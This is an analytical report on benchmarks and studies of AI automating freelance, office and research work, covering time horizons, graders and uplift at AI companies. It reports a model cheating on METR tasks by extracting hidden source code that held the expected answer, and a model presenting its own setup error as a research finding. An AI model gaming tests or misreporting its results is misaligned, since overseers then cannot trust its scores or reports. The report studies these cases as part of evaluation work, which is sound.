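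Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on July 1, after the government lifted its restrictions. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now shows a score of 15.8%, which matches 38 out of 240 projects. The testers probably ran the missing projects later, with the model completing three of them.

The most recent scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which reports 41.3% for the model of that name. Anthropic released the model on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

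| Model | Scores published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Earlier in 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
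| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

With only 240 projects, a score near 20% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the differences between Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. The jump to Fable 5.2 is far too large for that, and Anthropic got the higher score without using the model's highest effort setting.

The kind of work in the index may explain much of the jump. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, which are common in these projects. Its score on a test of reading charts from images also rose, from 44.8% for Fable 5.1 to 73.4%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, it rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. These results suggest that AI became much better at design and media projects and somewhat better at other office work. The Remote Labor Index alone could give the impression that AI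 had become more than twice as good at professional work in general.

### How much of the rise came from better testing

Elicitation means the tools, time, budget and instructions that testers give a model. Poor elicitation, such as the first round's one-hour limit and missing software, can hide a lot of ability. The budget was also small, as computing cost an average of $2.34 per submission, compared with $633 for the professional. The choice of tools mattered too, as GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands but only 0.8% when it had to operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

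For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, when the work required it, a powerful graphics chip. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more for the same amount of text. The testers also added an AI critic that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This helped because the models doing the projects usually overrated their own output.

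The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better working conditions. Running the 2025 models again under the new conditions would separate the two effects. Until then, the most useful comparison is within the July round, where Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same time limit and programs. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because Fable 5 had three times the budget.

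Some features of the index still push scores down. It leaves out most writing, one of the things AI does best. The professional may have revised the work after client feedback, whereas the AI gets none, and in the first round it was instructed not to ask questions. The freelancers also chose which samples to sell, and people tend to show their better work.

### Office assignments

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the economy and mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other people from the same occupation compare the AI's answer with a professional's without knowing which is which. The test is one-shot, meaning the model receives a single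 request with any files it needs and returns a single answer.

The published scores come from a public subset of 220 tasks. In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

GPT-5.2 also took the Remote Labor Index and scored 2.5%. Both tests count a tie as a success and use human judges, so the gap of nearly 70 points must come mostly from the work itself and how the testers set it up. GDPval tasks require the kinds of files that language models handle well. They are also shorter on average, and one weak drawing can't ruin an otherwise good set. Mazeika and colleagues interpret high GDPval scores as a sign that AI can help professionals, and think their own index better measures whether it can replace them on a whole project.

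That seems right for an animator, but less so for a researcher or a manager, who mostly produces documents and analysis. GDPval's tasks are closer to research and management in format than the Remote Labor Index's are. Its weakness is that somebody has already gathered the relevant information. When OpenAI removed some context from the prompts, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what the person wanted.

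*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Mercor, requires the model to find the information itself. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the 480 tasks. The model works in a simulated project with its own documents, spreadsheets and messages, and must decide which of them matter. It passes a task only if its answer meets every item on a checklist. The best model at the launch in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt, and Google reported 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro a month later. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They are still useful for comparison with GDPval, on which models of about the same age matched professionals most of the time. The all-or-nothing checklist in APEX-Agents is stricter than GDPval's comparison with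 a professional's work, so the need to search for files explains only part of the difference.

An earlier test, *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino et al., 2025), used freelance software jobs from Upwork for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. The jobs included small bug fixes for $50 and a new feature for $32,000. In some tasks the model wrote the code, and in others it acted as the manager and chose between proposals from several freelancers. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public subset and made the same choice as the real manager in 44.9% of the management tasks. The management tasks are an early attempt to test judgement, but a model scores by agreeing with one manager's decision, whether or not that decision was good.

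### Why a high score can overstate what AI can do

The briefs are unusually complete. Mazeika and colleagues removed any project that needed information from outside the brief and its files, and asked the freelancers for whatever was missing. In the apartment project, the client had noted a door between the living room and the veranda. Real clients often leave out such details, and a good designer notices and asks. The tests also contain little of the unwritten company context that real work often depends on.

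In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give two more reasons why test scores can overstate practical value. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train models for particular tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff on work it does regularly.

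Automated grading can inflate scores much more. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier systems, in line with the human evaluators, then tried it on two models it had never graded.

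| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, this means the automated judge accepted at least 28 submissions that people had rejected. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a developer tell whether a new version had improved. But anyone who relied on its absolute score would have thought GPT-5.5 could do almost three times as many projects as it actually could.

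The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's weakness at using professional software. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its shape. The AI critic in the new set-up may have made things worse, because if a model keeps revising until an AI reviewer finds no more faults, those that remain will tend to be ones that AI reviewers miss.

GDPval has a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

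Human judges can also be too lenient. In the first round they spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, which was enough when the faults were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer and judges to agree less often as AI work improves. In a short inspection, judges could easily miss a structural error in a building plan or a wrong assumption deep in a spreadsheet.

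Even an accurate automation rate is not the share of work that a client would give to AI, because the client doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a professional if it fails. This saves money only when:

success rate > (cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ price of the professional

For the median $200 project, with $50 of computing and $10 of checking, AI has to succeed more than 30% of the time to save money. If computing costs $150, the most that the July testers allowed Fable 5, the threshold rises to 80%. For a $633 project, it is about 25% even at the higher cost. The real thresholds are probably lower, because the testers set their budgets so that most attempts would finish below the limit. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% would be high enough for many larger projects, but not for small ones with high computing costs. The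 calculation also assumes that the client notices every failure, and the fake bathroom picture gives some reason to doubt that.

### Why longer projects are not harder for AI

In programming tests, AI usually fails more often on tasks that take people longer. Researchers use this pattern to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The Center for AI Safety didn't find this pattern in the Remote Labor Index. When it grouped projects by how long the professional had taken, each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

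The likely reason is that the index mixes very different kinds of work. Skilled people can quickly transcribe a short music recording or play a fast video game to find its faults, but current models can't do either reliably. Yet a model can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. Across such a mixture, the kind of work affects success more than its length does. Length could still matter within one kind of work. For example, a model might manage a short animation but lose track of a long one.

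There are too few data to settle whether success falls as projects get longer. In the July round, GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes across all project lengths, and even Fable 5 had only 38. About 16% of the projects have no recorded completion time, and freelancers reported the other times themselves. The results are good evidence against a steep fall, but a gradual one could easily go undetected.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), a much larger MIT study of written work, points the same way. It tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does, and workers in those occupations supplied more than 17,000 evaluations of the answers. The results mostly showed AI improving at most tasks together, like a rising tide, rather than suddenly mastering one group of tasks and then the next, like a series of waves. On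 tasks that take people three to four hours, AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

If that trend continued, AI would complete most such tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. The forecast is based on AI models from 2025 and earlier, so it may already underestimate the pace of progress. However, the study covers only written tasks, and work needs only minimally sufficient quality to count as a success. The team estimates that AI would take several years longer to produce work that a colleague would call good.

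These results make it risky to use task length to predict the automation of research or management. A six-month research project may still be within AI's abilities, since much of that time may go on work that a model does quickly. A director may need only five minutes to reject a proposed merger, but that decision might still be harder for AI than a week's worth of drafting.

### What a score of 100% would mean

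To score 100% on the Remote Labor Index, an AI system would have to turn the complete brief for every project into work that a reasonable client would accept in place of the professional's. The projects include editing video, modelling jewellery, drawing floor plans, building games and analysing data. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a system that could do all this without special training for the test would probably have many of the general skills that let people learn new jobs. Calculators replaced people who did arithmetic but could not do the jobs those people took next, whereas this kind of AI might be able to. To make special training harder, the team keeps 230 of the 240 projects private.

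Such a score would put a great deal of freelance income at risk, although the effect on demand would depend on how clients responded, which OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* examines with Upwork. It would also be strong evidence that AI could do many of the self-contained parts of research and management, such as preparing a chart or building a financial model to a clear specification.

It would reveal much less about the rest of those jobs. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded, such as tutoring a client or managing a project. Some of that excluded work could be a weak link, and so could the choice of project. In the index, the client has already decided to redesign the bathroom or advertise the earbuds, so the AI never has to judge whether that was a good idea.

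## Tests on research tasks and on judgement

Researchers rarely test whether an AI system can decide what is worth doing, because such decisions are much harder to grade than a finished product like a floor plan. Most tests of research ability set the goal in advance and check whether the model reached it. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. METR and Epoch AI have recently added tasks that depend more on the model's own judgement, and models do clearly worse on them.

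### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with the relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It defined each task's length as the average time of those who succeeded, and estimated the length of tasks that nobody finished.

METR then gives the same tasks to a model, records which ones it completes and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer:

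chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, because when t equals h the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1). It is not how long the model works, which may be minutes. With a horizon of 27 hours and b = 1, the curve looks like this:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
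|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 108 hours | 20% |

Someone who wants to hand over work may prefer a stricter standard, such as the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. That length is h / 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b = 1 and about a tenth if b = 0.6. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, these are 6 hours 45 minutes and about 2 hours 40 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they do a morning's work.

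The success rate a task requires depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. A 50% success rate is fine for code that must pass a set of tests, since the user can run the model again. It is much worse for a market analysis that people will act on without checking.

### Up to 27 hours

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days of a skilled person's time. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the people METR tested.

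METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, gives a figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling about every four months. That is slightly slower than METR's estimate, but METR changed the tasks in between. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for another year, the longest would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

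The doubling time of METR's horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human timings, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were consistently too fast or too slow by as much as people differ from one another. An error of that size would turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts. Counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

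Successive doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 METR tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so a doubling today probably represents more progress than a doubling did when horizons were a few minutes long.

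Cheating can distort the figures too. In its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If a company gave such a model a target that was easy to game, the model could score well without doing useful work.

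METR also keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough. When models complete nearly every task in a set, the estimated time horizon comes to depend on a few long tasks and on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the fitting method that lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Longer tasks would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

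### Shorter horizons on real research

METR's figures come from self-contained tasks, most of them in software. On the freelance projects in the previous section, project length did not predict failure. Horizons are much shorter on the work that AI companies give to their own agents.

Without human help, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's longest. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computing jobs that produce a new model, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

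The gap looks larger at the stricter standard. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from general benchmark scores that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. He says this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work, which would make the internal figure about 12 minutes.

Naam is right that real work is harder for AI than test tasks, but his ratio is probably too high. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, and METR's measurements two months later reached about the same length only at the easier 50% standard. The figure also describes the best model from any company, not the ones OpenAI's staff were using. When Naam compares the same models, the ratio falls to 33. Some tasks that staff give to agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

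If horizons on real research doubled as fast as METR's, even a tenfold gap would delay forecast dates by only a year. Naam's more important claim is that they double more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is only four months of data from one company, but if the pattern continued, test scores would overstate AI's usefulness in research by more each year.

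### Tasks without an answer key

METR has begun to test judgement directly. In one new task, based on its own staff's work, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR researchers score the design. The staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

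Designing an evaluation means working out what would be worth knowing, then finding a task that reveals it and that a model cannot pass with a trick. METR may learn nothing new from a design even if it is clear, detailed and feasible. This may explain why METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would want to use.

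The result would be easier to interpret alongside a score for human researchers, since many of their proposals also lead to nothing useful. A total of zero means more if METR's staff usually find their colleagues' first drafts useful than if they reject most of them.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR's evaluations have used a dataset of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes as a test of conceptual reasoning. No experiment can settle whether such an argument is good, so a model has to weigh the premises and notice what the argument leaves out. Researchers do much the same when they decide whether a colleague's idea deserves six months of work.

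If human ratings set the standard for this task, a model can lose marks for disagreeing with people who are wrong, which is also a weakness of SWE-Lancer's management tasks. This is a bigger problem for philosophical arguments than for labelling tweets, because people disagree more about the arguments.

In June, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) found a similar weakness in an Anthropic model on a longer piece of work. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

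By September, METR had tested a successor on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) calls the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, largely because of its strong performance on the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

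### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI took its tests from work its staff do regularly. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, so the tasks were closer to a job than GDPval's tasks were.

For each task, Epoch AI wrote a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee, and staff graded the models' work by hand. A model's score is the share of rubric items its work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

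In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues explain that models may be meeting the easier items, so the score does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. All submissions would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had handed them in.

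The November round included newer models. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, at about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Neither met the employee standard on any task. Any model came closest when analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

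A model can meet 82% of requirements and still fail almost every task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 82%, the model meets all 20 only 2% of the time. This rises to 36% of the time if the chance is 95%, and to 82% if it is 99%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation suggests that usable work could arrive quite suddenly after a long period of respectable scores. It also explains why companies may see little benefit from AI that is already right about most things.

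Some failures came from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but it put so much into one chart that the chart was hard to read, while the human designer drew a simple one.

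The November round found similar faults. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and to keep their first attempt when they should have reconsidered it, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes the other faults harder to fix because a model that can't recognise better work is unlikely to revise its own.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks as AI masters them, the remaining ones will always look too hard for AI. The sample is also small and comes from a single research organisation with its own taste in charts and articles. Still, staff who do this work every day are well placed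 to say whether they would accept a model's output.

### Proofs before charts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

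One example is splitting the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. The proof means that no fast method can guarantee more unless fast methods exist for that whole family of hard problems.

OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and generations of leading mathematicians had tried to prove it since it was posed in 1859.

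These feats took more than patience. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Any explanation of why AI is weak at judgement therefore has to be consistent with AI having very original ideas.

AI has not automated work in the expected order of difficulty, which starts with labelling photographs, moves through freelance projects and office assignments, and ends with research. In the same month that Epoch AI's staff rejected an AI-made chart for being cluttered, an AI proof settled a question that had defeated specialists for two decades. Most people would have expected AI to produce an acceptable chart long before such a proof, although the comparison is imperfect because AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release and can use far more computing power on a famous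 problem than Epoch AI used on a chart.

### What an easily checked goal makes possible

The best explanation for this pattern is that proofs are easy to check. OpenAI released a version of its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Finding such a proof may take years, but a computer can check a formal version quickly, and nobody has to judge whether the proof is elegant or important.

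Developers can use a test in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can mark millions of attempts. It is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a laboratory chooses a new research direction.

Checking answers also helps when a model is in use. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is over 99%, and the checker will find it. A model can produce 5,000 research proposals just as easily, but somebody then has to pick the good one. The models in Epoch AI's test could not do this reliably, because they preferred their own work to better work by people.

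Other evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that other work may not have seen the same gain. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Players make a long series of choices whose value only becomes clear later, which looks a lot like judgement, but every run still ends in a clear win or loss.

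Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks AI does well. OpenAI's agents fail at most complex coding tasks on inference, although software is usually easier to check than a research plan. The size of the existing code and the number of unwritten requirements probably matter. Companies' priorities matter too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Both subjects have checkable answers, so the difference must come from something else, such as what each company chose to train for.

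In research and management, prestige and difficulty are poor guides to what AI will do first. Making a model train faster is highly skilled work, but the result is easy to check by timing the training run, so AI may be able to do this before it can write a good two-page summary of what a team learned. Drug discovery also has measurable goals, but a trial takes years to show whether a drug works. A company's decision to enter a new market is harder still to evaluate, because the owners never find out what would have happened if it had stayed out.

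Even in mathematics, people had already done an important part of the work. Khot recognized that his question was worth asking. Other researchers then spent years showing how much would follow if the answer was yes, which made the conjecture important long before anyone could prove it. An AI system that could prove any true statement would transform mathematics, but somebody would still have to choose the statements, because a proof checker can't measure how interesting they are.

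### Is judgement a lasting barrier?

Those who see judgement as a lasting barrier can point to the shortage of training data. Research results often take years to arrive, and faster chips do not shorten the wait. Expert opinions arrive sooner, but they are expensive and experts disagree. If models are also poor judges of their own work, they can't easily replace the experts.

AI companies still rely on people for these decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, so it evidently expects AI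 to take over at least some of this work.

Others think the delay will be a matter of months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Roughly, they mean that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would need good research judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up its own development.

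Both forecasts rely mainly on estimates of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and much less on tests of judgement. But the tests also show improvement. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, and METR's ratings for evaluation design rose within a year. If the two Epoch AI rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between October and November. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the new model close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its weak spots are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

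This makes it hard to believe that judgement is a fixed barrier. But the evidence that it lags by only months is much weaker. The improvement METR found rests on two verbal ratings a year apart, and OpenAI's score in Epoch AI's tests did not rise between its two models. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The delay is probably also longer for some kinds of judgement than for others. A designer can tell within seconds that a chart is cluttered, and most colleagues will agree, so a developer could collect thousands of these verdicts and train on them. METR's staff need longer to decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful, but they don't have to wait for a result. Choosing a research programme or a corporate strategy gives the least feedback, so AI would have to apply skills it learned on other tasks. The two sides disagree mainly about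 whether those skills carry over, and nobody has yet tested this on decisions whose outcomes take years to arrive.

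## Measured speed-ups of researchers and AI companies

Whether a model saves or wastes a researcher's time depends on how long its answers take to check as well as how many tasks it passes, so a model that fails half its tasks can still save time. Researchers therefore also measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it, or with a newer model than with an older one. METR has run experiments on individual programmers and examined the records of a whole company, Anthropic.

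### Experiments on programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Even afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the models they used are long obsolete. Their misjudgement still matters because much of the evidence about AI companies comes from staff estimating their own speed.

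METR started a second round in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no speed-up. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most.

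One way around this problem is to give everyone AI and vary only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud. They randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. All participants had the same task and up to eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose.)

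People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8. That is a large gain from one change of model, and it comes on top of any speed-up from Opus 4.6. But this ratio compares hours of work, and the scripts people had after the same number of hours may have differed much less. Suppose four hours of work with Opus 4.6 cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20, and four more hours cut it only to 18. Someone with Fable 5 who reached 18 minutes in four hours would have saved four hours of work, but their script would run only two minutes faster than one made with Opus 4.6 in the same time.

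A fixed task also leaves out the decision to do it, whereas in a company somebody must judge whether a faster script is worth a day's work. The pilot's goal was easy to check with a clock, and AI has improved most on tasks with easily checked goals. METR counted only active human time, but a researcher's results also depend on how long the experiments take to run.

Comparing hours on a set task also misses gains that come from choosing different work. Outside an experiment, people choose their work partly according to what AI makes easier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because coding them took a day or two, and that staff now try far more of them with AI.

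### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's largest study of uplift, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at results for Anthropic as a whole. From August 12 to October 29, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed benchmark scores, headcount, computing power and records of how staff used AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's longer list of the material it reviewed, which includes measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing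 the data. METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

The records of unreleased models were valuable because companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. METR could date each model by the day most employees got access to it. The internal models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

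METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Index, other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times |

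At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, an acceleration hardly anyone would have noticed, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

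METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look too steep. The second is that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own record is the better guide. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic may also have tuned its recent models too closely to benchmarks, which would inflate the 1.9 figure.

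Most of the METR team settled on an overall figure of about 2, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR is unsure how far it extends to the messier work on which models do worse.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It said this guess was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thought causes other than AI played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

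The 80% applies to the extra progress, so AI's part of the speed-up is smaller than the total. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. If the total speed-up were 1.3 or 3, the same calculation would give a factor of about 1.2 or 2.1.

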